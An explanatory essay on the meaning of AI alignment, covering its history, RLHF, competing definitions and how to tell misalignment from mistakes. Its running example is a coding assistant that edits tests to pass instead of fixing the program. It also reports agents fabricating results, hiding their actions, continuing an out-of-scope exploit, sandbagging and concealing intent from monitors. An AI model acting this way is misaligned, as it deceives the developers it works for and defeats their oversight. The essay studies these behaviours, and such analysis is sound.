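# What AI alignment means, and how measuring it differs from diagnosing misalignment

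## What does it mean to call an AI system aligned?

AI alignment is the agreement between an AI system and something people want it to match, such as a user's instructions, a company's intentions or human values. It is also the name of the research field that tries to bring about this agreement and check whether it holds. Researchers began using the term in the mid-2010s to discuss machines more capable than people, which nobody had built. From about 2022, developers also used it for the language models behind ordinary chatbots and coding tools. Both uses are current, so two people who say "alignment" may well mean different things.

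*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) bases its analysis on the grammatical point that alignment is a relation. "The model is aligned" is incomplete in the same way as "the shop is nearer". A complete claim names both the thing that does the matching and its alignment target, the thing it should match.

Definitions differ a good deal on what an AI system should be aligned with. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on catastrophic risk from AI, defines a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which can be one person, an institution or all of humanity. The values of these entities can conflict, so an assistant that serves its principal (the person or body it acts for) may do so in ways that harm everyone else.

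People argue less about what is being aligned than about what it should be aligned with, but it matters just as much. A recommender system that picks videos to maximise clicks may be perfectly aligned if we compare the software's output with what its designers intended. Jha and colleagues point out that critics call the same kind of system misaligned because they look at the software in use, among real viewers, and compare the result with a social good such as cohesion or truthfulness. The critics and the designers can therefore reach opposite verdicts even if they agree on every fact about the system.

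### Where the term came from

This worry predates the term "alignment". Norbert Wiener raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when draughts-playing programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. Wiener compared such machines to magic in fairy tales, which grants wishes literally, and concluded that users must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

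He attached a condition that later retellings tend to drop. The warning concerns machines that act so fast, or so irreversibly, that nobody can step in before the action is complete. If a factory owner gives a machine a badly chosen purpose but counts his stock every week, he can step in before it ruins him.

The modern vocabulary of alignment dates from around 2014, and much of it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which MIRI announced on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), used "aligned" for "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". A month later, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) described a system "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations". The target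 had shifted from humanity's interests to the programmers' motivations, although the two papers had the same two lead authors.

*Corrigibility* also argues that knowing what people want does not by itself make an agent tend to do it, which explains why these researchers thought they needed a separate word. Suppose programmers build an agent that ranks every possible future by some score, and then realise that they chose the wrong score. The agent may be clever enough to work out what they meant, but it still ranks futures by the score it has. Futures in which the programmers replace that score rank low, so the agent has a reason to stop them.

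Soares and colleagues thought that penalizing an agent for deceiving its programmers would only give it a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the penalty fails to cover. In their view, a system that runs such a search is already misaligned with its programmers, even if the search never succeeds. This standard is demanding because a system could behave impeccably for years and still fail it.

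Accounts differ on who coined the term. In the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested it to the institute in 2014. MIRI was still using "Friendly AI" in drafts on 23 October of that year and was using "aligned AI" by 20 November. Another participant asked Russell at an event, and he said he had not coined the term. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say their own corrigibility paper introduced the phrase "AI alignment problem", but the phrase does not appear in the version on MIRI's website. Jha and colleagues date the phrase "AI alignment" on its own to about 2016.

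The dispute over credit came with a difference in wording that matters more. Russell wrote of "value alignment". In an essay for Edge, he argued that a machine may be superb at maximising its goal and still make decisions that look stupid to any ordinary person, if the goal is not well aligned with human values. Bensinger recalled that MIRI dropped "value" because it did not want people to mistake the problem of learning human values for the whole alignment problem. Taylor (2016) lists eight research areas that MIRI's side had in view, some about specifying the right objective and some about avoiding large side effects when the objective is slightly wrong. The shorter name won, and *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another forum post, follows its spread to a newsletter and a discussion forum in 2018 and to Wikipedia in 2020.

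### How a language model becomes an assistant

All of this concerned hypothetical machines. Language models gave alignment a practical meaning, and the reason lies in how developers make them.

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. It starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with no useful settings. In pretraining, developers feed it text collected mostly from the internet, have it guess each next word or fragment of a word, and adjust the parameters after each guess to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. Over a very large amount of text, the model picks up grammar, facts, some ability to reason, and the habits of the people who wrote the text. Pretraining doesn't reward helpfulness, so a model fresh from it may well follow a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists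 of them.

OpenAI's GPT-3 had abilities that it was not disposed to use on request. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay on how the meaning of "alignment" has drifted, recalls that GPT-3 did not follow instructions, but that a clever user could still get it to do useful work. For example, a user who wanted the French for "apple" would type a short list of fruits with their translations, ending with "apple" and a blank, and the model would fill it in.

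Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out to supply that disposition. They called the pretraining objective itself "misaligned", since predicting the next word on a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they applied to GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors:

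1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how well people would like it.
3. The first model then produced answers to prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the first model towards answers that score highly. No person judged the answers at this stage.

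OpenAI named the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. The smaller model was more useful to the people giving it instructions, which is good evidence that alignment in this sense is different from raw ability.

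Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and they did not claim to have captured human values. Even within that group, contractors agreed with one another on only about 73 per cent of comparisons. One of their results shows why it matters what a model is aligned with. When they instructed the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of equal size because it had become better at following instructions.

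Many current systems do more than answer questions. Here, an agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The surrounding software lets the model open files, run commands or search the web, returns the results to it as text, and repeats the cycle until the job is done. Models often also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act. It is useful for understanding why an agent did something, but it is text generated by the same model, so it may leave out or misdescribe what led to the action.

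### The edited tests

A developer gives a coding assistant one instruction, which is to get a failing test suite to pass by tonight. A test suite is a set of small checks that each run part of a program and compare the result with the right answer. Several checks are failing because the program adds up invoices wrongly. The assistant edits the tests to expect the wrong totals, so by evening every check passes but the invoices are still wrong.

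Whether the assistant is misaligned depends on the standard used to judge it. It followed the literal instruction, since the developer asked for a passing test suite before tonight and has one. But its behaviour plainly falls short of what the developer intended, because people who ask for passing tests nearly always want a working program and treat the tests as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Ouyang and colleagues would judge the assistant by what the developer intended, because they count implicit intentions as part of the target. In the Edge essay, Russell answers the objection that the developer should have asked more carefully. Researchers like to say that the decisions were fine and only the goal was wrong, which is not the system's fault. He argues that we would not accept this excuse from a person, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how to get it.

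A stricter usage, often called intent alignment, depends on what the system was trying to do. The assistant may have concluded that the tests were out of date and the program's totals were correct. In that case, it was trying to give the developer what she wanted and made a mistake. Or it may have identified the fault in the program, found it hard to repair, and changed the tests knowing she didn't want that. Only the second case is misalignment in the stricter sense, even though the edited files could be identical in both.

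Jha and colleagues describe three broad ideals of alignment, and the case looks different under each. Under Task Reliability, a system is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible. By that standard the assistant is misaligned regardless of what it was trying to do, and so is an honest assistant that reported at midnight that it could not find the bug. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* rejects this usage, since an AI can fail to do what we want simply because it doesn't know how. Under Social Judiciousness, one would also consider the customers who receive the invoices and the company that set a deadline and had nobody review the changes. Researchers concerned with Takeover Avoidance, which means preventing AI systems from pursuing harmful ends beyond human control, would not see a few altered tests as a threat in themselves. They would want to know whether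 the assistant was pursuing a passing result as an end in itself, and whether it would conceal that when the stakes were higher.

These disagreements have practical consequences. Suppose the assistant's maker responds by penalising every chain of thought that mentions tampering with tests. The logs will look better, and someone who judges alignment by visible behaviour may record an improvement. Jha and colleagues cite the worry that such training can leave the bad behaviour in place and teach a model to hide its intent. Anyone concerned with takeover would then consider the assistant worse than before.

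People who agree on a definition still have to find out whether the assistant meets it, and they can do that in two ways. They can measure its alignment by giving it many jobs like this one, with different programs and deadlines, and counting how often it tampers with tests it should have left alone. They can also diagnose misalignment by establishing what caused this one edit, including whether the assistant knew that the developer wanted the program fixed.

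## How do glossaries, laws and AI developers define alignment?

Most published definitions of alignment mention human intentions, human values or both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review backed by 29 governments, defines it as an AI system's propensity to "use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values, or norms". Its glossary adds that these can be the intentions and values of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

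A propensity is a tendency, so a system can be more or less aligned under this definition. A propensity is also separate from ability, as the comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 suggested.

The "or" in the definition is a more serious problem, because it lets a chatbot count as both aligned and misaligned. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to write an essay that she intends to hand in, although she values learning to write and her school has a norm against submitting other people's work. A chatbot that writes the essay acts in line with her intention but against the school's norm. The same glossary defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. A chatbot that regularly writes such essays therefore meets both definitions, until someone decides whose wishes count and which kind of wish comes first. The most common pairing,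 "intentions and values", has the same gap. It joins two of the five targets that the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists, but gives no rule for when they conflict.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, treats alignment as something developers do. Its glossary defines alignment as "Creating/modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values" and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. But a system could behave as intended in every situation anyone has looked at and still have goals that nobody intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a wider activity that includes forward alignment, which is training a system to be aligned, and backward alignment, which is evaluating and governing the result and updating what people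 require of it.

Jha and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act also refers to "alignment with human intent" and to evaluating models with appropriate technical tools. They object that the Act's discussion of auditing does not distinguish between the different meanings of "alignment". An auditor looking for demographic bias needs quite different methods from one checking whether a model can copy itself to other computers. The phrase "alignment with human intent" also leaves out values, so the essay-writing chatbot counts as aligned if the student is the human in question.

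Some definitions of alignment include outcomes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from the usual wording about intentions and values, then adds that systems must not produce unintended or harmful outcomes. This makes alignment cover most of what people mean by safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues for keeping alignment and safety separate. Engineers who build safety-critical systems know that a machine can meet a well-meant specification and still hurt someone. If developers treat "the system does what we intended" as a safety finding, they can skip the separate work of looking for unforeseen hazards. The second position seems stronger, because a definition that rules out every harmful outcome leaves no way to describe an aligned system that causes an accident.

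### What developers write

OpenAI defines alignment through a long document about behaviour, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and will meet situations that their instructions do not address.

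The Model Spec is more specific than the glossaries about whose intent counts. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A "chain of command" explains which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. The other values cover everyone else. Care, for example, includes considering the circumstances of people the model's work affects and following relevant social norms.

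Faithfulness to the student's intent favours writing her essay, while human agency favours helping her write it. OpenAI explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These principles give a model more to reason with than "intentions and values", but it still has to weigh one against the other. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that several principles already agree on the answers to many of the new examples, so those examples don't teach a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases like this one. Mowshowitz otherwise considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

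OpenAI treats alignment with the Spec as a matter of degree. It says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the update, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters. The same report compares the Spec with the constitution, a written set of principles that OpenAI's rival Anthropic uses to guide its models. At both companies, the target is a text that the developer wrote. The Singapore glossary distinguishes verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification, from validation, which means ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. A company could therefore verify that its model fully meets its own document without validating that either the document or the model meets those needs.

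Other companies use the vocabulary differently. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes IBM on "misaligned actions", meaning actions by AI agents that conflict with relevant human values, ethical considerations, guidelines and policies. IBM's examples include people using an agent beyond its intended purpose, so a customer's misuse can count as the agent's misalignment. Google, in the May 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, used the heading "Misaligned AI" for the risk of "systems acting adversarially against humans". An agent that ignores an office policy on naming files is misaligned in IBM's sense but not in Google's.

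| Source | What has to match | With whom | Target | A matter of degree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | A system's propensity to use its capabilities | Developers, users, communities or society, depending on context | Intentions, values or norms | Yes |
| *Singapore Consensus* | The AI that developers create or modify | Not stated | Intended behaviour, goals and values | Not stated |
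| EU AI Act, as Jha and colleagues quote it | AI | "Human", with no further detail | Intent | Not stated |
| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | Behaviour and its outcomes | Humans in general | Intentions and values, with no unintended or harmful outcomes | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | A model's behaviour | OpenAI, developers and users, within a chain of command | Human intent, plus four other values | Yes: current models meet it only in part |
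| IBM, as *Unmitigated?* quotes it | Single actions by an agent | Not stated | Relevant values, ethics, guidelines and policies | Judged action by action |
| Google, 2024, from the same study | A system's conduct towards people | Humans in general | No adversarial action | Not stated |

### Three ideals under one name

Jha and colleagues trace wordings like these to the three ideals under which the edited tests looked so different. The ideals differ in what has to match and what it should match.

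Under Task Reliability, alignment means that behaviour developers can measure locally matches what they intend. Under Social Judiciousness, it means that an AI system in use among real people and institutions meets some outside moral standard. A system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. Such harm may start with unrepresentative training data, or with powerful people who use a well-functioning system for manipulation. Takeover Avoidance concerns the outcome that a very capable future system works towards. The worry is that such a system would have an incentive to hide its real objective until people could no longer interfere. Google's 2024 heading belongs under Takeover Avoidance, while most of OpenAI's Spec is closer to Task Reliability.

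Their main example of a conflict is hallucination, when a model presents false information as fact. Suppose a developer halves its chatbot's hallucination rate. Task Reliability improves because users wanted accurate answers, and Social Judiciousness probably improves because the chatbot passes on less misinformation. The effect on Takeover Avoidance depends on what else the model can do with a more accurate picture of the world, which may include its own situation, such as whether it is being tested and what the testers look for. If the model has aims that its developers would reject, this knowledge could help it evade their oversight or sandbag, which means performing below its real ability on an evaluation. Someone with this worry may therefore object to a lower hallucination rate unless it comes with specific countermeasures.

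The disagreement comes from different ideas about what causes harm. If harm comes mostly from incompetent systems, such as software that learns a crude association from biased police records, nearly any gain in accuracy is welcome. But if it comes from capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, greater accuracy can make things worse.

The example shows that such a conflict is possible but gives little indication of its size. Jha and colleagues list as an open research question how often work on hallucination also increases the capabilities that matter for scheming. The answer probably depends on the method. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" reduces hallucination without teaching it anything new about its situation, whereas improving its knowledge across the board might well teach it more about its situation.

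The way people test for alignment creates another tension. "Everything the system does is something we want" and "the system does nothing we don't want" are logically equivalent, but testers check the first by looking at a fixed task and the second by searching a huge range of possible behaviour for anything unwanted. A model can therefore improve on the first check and get worse on the second. Jha and colleagues give the example of a model whose training improves its mathematics scores but which hallucinates more than its predecessors, and they report higher hallucination rates for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than for GPT-4.5. The better scores count as progress under Task Reliability, while the other two ideals give more weight to the second check because they concern side effects.

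Jha and colleagues give two replies to the objection that all of this is one ideal with several parts. The first is that if a single intervention can advance one ideal and set back another, no single ideal can unite them. This doesn't follow, since a drug can help the heart and damage the kidneys, and doctors still have a single concept of health. The second reply is better. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must mostly think it implausible, and a broader definition would not resolve that disagreement about facts.

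A more modest objection is that the ideals sometimes conflict but mostly converge in practice. Jha and colleagues accept part of this. Filtering harmful material out of training data can serve both Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance with little loss of useful abilities, and outside evaluations of models can serve all three ideals. But they reply that "evaluation" covers very different procedures, so an official who orders one may get an audit for demographic bias when the worry was self-replication, or the reverse. They also say that anyone who claims broad convergence needs to give a positive argument for it, and that they have not found one in the published literature.

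This reply shows that a vague word can lead an official to order the wrong test, but not that the two tests conflict, since a regulator with enough money could order both. The burden of proof is also less one-sided than Jha and colleagues suggest, because nobody has measured how often the ideals conflict either. For now, it seems reasonable to expect the ideals to agree on much everyday work and to conflict on interventions that make a model more knowledgeable or change how its reasoning looks to an overseer.

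### Is "alignment" an empty placeholder?

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, criticize the word "alignment" for having no shared definition that can be put into practice. They compare it to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a term that rallies people because each group can read its own meaning into it. They call it a "rhetorical placeholder" for a relation between people and machines that is hard to object to in principle. For example, almost everyone can support AI that respects human values if the values and the humans are left unspecified.

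*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers use the narrower phrase "value alignment". It covers 172 papers from the literature up to November 2023, 85 of which were read closely. Researchers broadly agree on the idea, but their definitions are "diverse and often shallow", where papers give one at all. Some define value alignment as coordinating the objective functions of people and machines, meaning the scores that each tries to maximise. Others state a broad goal without saying how to reach it, and one paper defines value alignment in terms of preferences among norms.

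At the full-text stage of their main search, McKinlay and colleagues kept only papers that tried to define value alignment and also discussed its challenges. These papers should contain better definitions than the field at large, which makes the finding more striking. Because of this selection, we can't use the sample to estimate how often researchers in general leave the definition out.

McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. The process aims to express abstract values and carry them out in diverse contexts, while managing the cognitive limits of both sides and balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. This definition accounts for disagreement and change. However, it is hard to use as a standard, because one can ask whether the process is going well, but the definition sets no point at which a particular system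 counts as aligned.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on value alignment in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 91 per cent named no specific group of people whose values the AI should follow. The first figure is less certain because it can be unclear what counts as a definition, and pairs of readers agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined value. The sample also came from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human feedback, so it represents that tradition better than moral philosophy. Still, the two reviews used different methods and reached similar conclusions.

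Vague wording can have consequences outside research. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because Anthropic described its method as value-aligned, and that nobody had independently evaluated the claim.

Still, "empty" describes the slogans about alignment better than it describes the work. Kirk and colleagues observe that the idea can't stay abstract once it is applied to data. To train a model, somebody has to write guidelines for the people who rate its answers, and those guidelines settle which behaviour counts as good. The people who write them therefore choose what "alignment" means in practice, often without saying so in public.

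### Would qualified terms help?

As one remedy, Jha and colleagues recommend using qualified terms instead of "alignment" alone, especially for the stand-ins that researchers study because the systems they worry about don't exist yet. Their example is "Preference Alignment", which a system has if it has something like preferences and those preferences are desirable by some moral standard. A critic can then dispute whether a language model has preferences, or whether the standard is a good one, without taking a position on AI takeover. Supporters can debate among themselves whether progress on the stand-in brings them closer to the real goal.

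But a qualifier can be as vague as the word it qualifies. Researchers already write about thick, collective, socioaffective and decolonial alignment, and a reader new to these terms still has to look them up. The two reviews found people using "value alignment", which is also a qualified term, without defining it.

Kirk and colleagues propose a more demanding standard, under which researchers report two decisions whenever they collect data for alignment. The first is whether the data concern a broad quality, such as which answer is better, or specific named traits, such as honesty. The second is whether the researchers prescribe what those traits mean or let each rater interpret them. Suppose two teams both say they trained a model to be harmless. One gave its raters a detailed rulebook and treated disagreement as error. The other left "harmless" undefined to record how people differ. Both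 could call the result "harmlessness alignment", so people using the model couldn't tell from the label which approach was taken, even though the difference matters to them.

Ouyang and colleagues described plainly, without a special term, which model they aligned, what they aligned it with, and whose preferences they used.

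## Is a harmful result enough to call a system misaligned?

People who agree on a target may still judge misalignment differently. Some judge by results, and would call the coding assistant misaligned if customers end up paying the wrong amount. Others compare its behaviour with a target set beforehand, such as "repair the program and leave the tests alone". A third group wants to know what the assistant was trying to do, which can't be determined from the invoices or the edited files.

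Results are usually the easiest of these to observe, since a company that sends out wrong invoices soon hears about it. But a bad result can have many causes, and the system having the wrong aims is only one of them.

### Judging before or after the event

Gerrit Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that outcomes alone cannot establish misalignment, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident or through outside events, and a misaligned system may happen to cause none. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most of today's language models, in 2000, 17 years before researchers introduced it. That system could reasonably have counted as aligned, given what people wanted and knew at the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone judging purely by consequences could relabel the system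 as misaligned, although it had not changed.

It is also unclear when someone who judges a system by its results should stop counting benefits and harms. The same system could be judged aligned in 2010, misaligned in 2030 and aligned again by 2050 if the benefits eventually outweighed the damage.

The word "intention" causes a similar problem. It can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Großmann points out that if people choose among these meanings only after something has gone wrong, they can describe almost any harm as unintended. Every failure can then be attributed to misalignment, and no test could show that a system was free of it. The remedy is to specify the intended target in advance, much as a court in a negligence case judges an action by what was knowable at the time.

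The comparison with negligence is good but doesn't fully support either side. Courts consider harm as well as conduct, so a careless driver who hits nobody normally owes no damages. But a driver can be negligent without knowing of the danger, if a reasonable person would have known. By that standard, an assistant that never checked whether the old totals were correct would be at fault even if it meant well. Judging a system by what it could have known therefore differs from judging it by what it knew, which matters for the stricter definitions below.

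### What the case for consequences gets right

Großmann contrasts this position with the consequence-sensitive one in *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025), which argues that human intentions are an incomplete target because they give a system too little guidance when it deals with several parties and do not justify its operation to the people it affects. Suppose the developer had asked the coding assistant to inflate every invoice by 2 per cent. An assistant that complied would match her intention exactly, but her customers would still have a complaint, and the fact that she wanted the invoices inflated would not answer it.

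According to Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), Gabriel and Keeling consider four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an earlier report that both philosophers helped write, lists eight ways an assistant can be misaligned among these parties. In six, the assistant disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, as the inflated invoices favour the user over society. In the other two, it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone, for example because it breaks.

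What counts as disproportionate depends on principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation. People can write those principles down in advance, so most of this account allows a system to be judged before its effects are known. The Transformer example is a problem mainly for the last two failures, because the report counts "destructive social consequences" as misalignment even if nobody could have foreseen them. Adding a foreseeability condition would fix this without changing the rest of the account.

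Consequences matter most when the target itself is bad. Suppose a company tunes its assistant to keep people chatting late into the night because long conversations are profitable. The assistant does what the company intended, so we would find nothing wrong if we only compared its behavior with the company's intentions. Gabriel and Keeling call this Type 4 misalignment, where a system advances the developer's interests at the user's expense. The users' lost sleep is evidence that the company chose the wrong target.

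But Lange argues that a company can wrong its users even if nobody suffers. In this view, developers of assistants that people rely on for months owe those people fiduciary duties, the kind a trustee owes a beneficiary. A trustee who puts a client's money into a relative's business has a conflict of loyalty even if the investment does well. Similarly, a company that lets engagement figures shape how its assistant treats people has divided loyalties even if nobody is worse off yet. If Lange is right, harm isn't necessary for this kind of misalignment.

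### Comparing behaviour with a target

Researchers can study behaviour without determining what happened inside the system. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, defines misalignment as a visible breakdown that the developer has to correct. It separates instruction misalignment, where the agent failed to carry out an explicit request, from intention misalignment, where the agent failed to work out what the developer meant beyond her literal words. The edited tests are an example of intention misalignment.

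This definition is practical, but the study records a case only if the developer objects in the conversation. If she quietly restores the tests herself, or never notices the change, the study records no misalignment. An assistant that hid its edit well would therefore look better than one that admitted to it. That is tolerable in a study of how collaboration breaks down, but it would be a serious flaw in a search for deception. The study also puts honest misunderstandings and deliberate shortcuts in the same category.

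### Motive and competence

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, proposed a definition in 2018 that separates misalignment from harmful results. An AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this "intent alignment" and said a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want. The definition has spread beyond computer science. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023), a philosophy paper, states the alignment problem in almost the same words.

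The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Christiano gives the example of an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. If it bought them because it believed the person liked apples, it was aligned but had a false belief, and it would switch to oranges on learning the truth. An assistant that bought apples to earn a commission from the grocer would have no such reason to switch, and might prefer that the person never mention wanting oranges.

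Motive and competence should be separated because they need different remedies. Better information makes a well-meaning assistant more useful but not more aligned. The same information may help an assistant with other aims pursue them, which was the earlier worry about hallucination. Christiano also thought the motive problem was more urgent. A system that is trying to help has a reason to ask when it is unsure what people want.

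Other researchers objected that this ranking puts some urgent problems under "competence". An AI that sincerely wants to help people would count as aligned even if it damaged their judgement, for instance by giving them persuasive but mistaken moral arguments. This is a fair objection to treating intent alignment as all of safety, but it doesn't show that motive and competence are the same thing.

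### Misalignment and mistake

In a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish two sources of harm, misalignment and mistakes. A system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developer, meaning the organisation that built it. An example is an AI that gives answers it knows are wrong but that pass its overseers' checks. A system makes a mistake when it doesn't know that its outputs will cause harm its developer did not intend, as when an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance.

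Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from misalignment because they require different defences. They recommend guarding against mistakes by making systems more capable, deploying them in stages, checking each action automatically, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight during training, then limiting the system's access and monitoring its actions as if it were an untrusted insider.

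Their definition of misalignment requires harm as well as knowledge. This suits a paper about preventing severe harm, but it leaves no name for a knowing departure that does no harm. Other investigators don't require harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. These included fabricating results and trying to hide what they had done. METR also applied the term "misalignment incident" to a 2026 hacking case involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Großmann quotes one of the agents, which recognised that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

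Researchers also distinguish two ways misalignment can get into a system. Outer alignment is the match between what developers want and the objective they train the system on, while inner alignment is the match between that objective and what the trained system ends up pursuing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of each failure, which it calls goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people grading them, but no more accurate. This is an outer failure because the feedback rewarded the wrong thing. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is an inner failure because collecting the coin was the right objective, but the agent had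 learned a different one that fitted the training levels equally well.

The coding assistant could have either problem. The failure is outer if its maker rewarded passing tests and didn't check for tampering. It is inner if its maker rewarded only working programs, but the assistant learned to aim at passing tests because the two always went together in training. Comparing behaviour with a target can miss either failure. A system with an outer failure can match its training objective perfectly and still not do what people want, while one with an inner failure can behave well in every situation that resembles its training and go wrong in the first situation that differs from it.

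### Four versions of the edited tests

The developer wants a working program, but in each version below, the assistant changes the tests to expect the wrong totals. The versions differ only in what the assistant knows and what happens next.

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing departure | The assistant finds the fault, can't repair it before the deadline, and changes the tests although it knows she wants the program fixed. Customers receive wrong invoices. | The assistant makes the same edit for the same reason. A colleague notices and restores the tests before any invoices go out. |
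| Unknowing departure | The assistant finds a tax notice in the project files and concludes that the tests are out of date. The notice was a draft that never took effect, and customers receive wrong invoices. | The assistant makes the same error about the tax notice. A colleague notices and restores the tests before any invoices go out. |

Judging only by results would make both cases in the right-hand column acceptable. That is dangerous in the case of the knowing departure, because an attentive colleague saved the company, and the assistant may well repeat its behavior when nobody is checking. Judging by results would also group the assistant that believed the draft notice with the one that knowingly cheated, even though removing the draft from the project files might be enough to prevent the first assistant's error.

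If the fixed target is a working program with honest tests, the assistant misses it in all four cases. On Christiano's definition, it is misaligned in the two cases where it knowingly departs from what was wanted, and wrong but not misaligned in the other two. If the assistant's maker also wanted honest tests, Shah and colleagues would apply "misalignment" only to the harmful knowing departure and "mistake" only to the harmful unknowing one. Christiano's grouping is more useful for diagnosis, because whether harm results depends on whether a colleague happens to look.

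### When a model believes what suits it

The table assumes that an assistant's departure is either knowing or unknowing. But suppose an assistant concludes that the program is faulty and fails three times to repair it. It then notices an ambiguous comment in the code, decides that the tests must be out of date after all, and edits them. It tells the developer that it has updated some old tests, and by then it may believe this. If it does, and sincere belief is enough to make the departure unknowing, the assistant made a mistake.

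Shah and colleagues would still count this as knowing if training had taught the model to form such beliefs. They imagine an AI stock trader whose training rewards making money and penalises insider trading only when someone catches it. This training might select for a trader that "honestly believes" its conduct was legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraud. They classify this trader as misaligned, which seems right. If sincere belief were an excuse, training that punishes only detected wrongdoing could produce systems that sincerely believe they did nothing wrong, and recorded misalignment would fall while behaviour got worse.

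A convenient belief can still be well founded, because tests do go out of date. The important question is whether the assistant would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence if that conclusion had made its job harder. Investigators can try to find out by rerunning the model in altered circumstances. The same question arises outside the laboratory with the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

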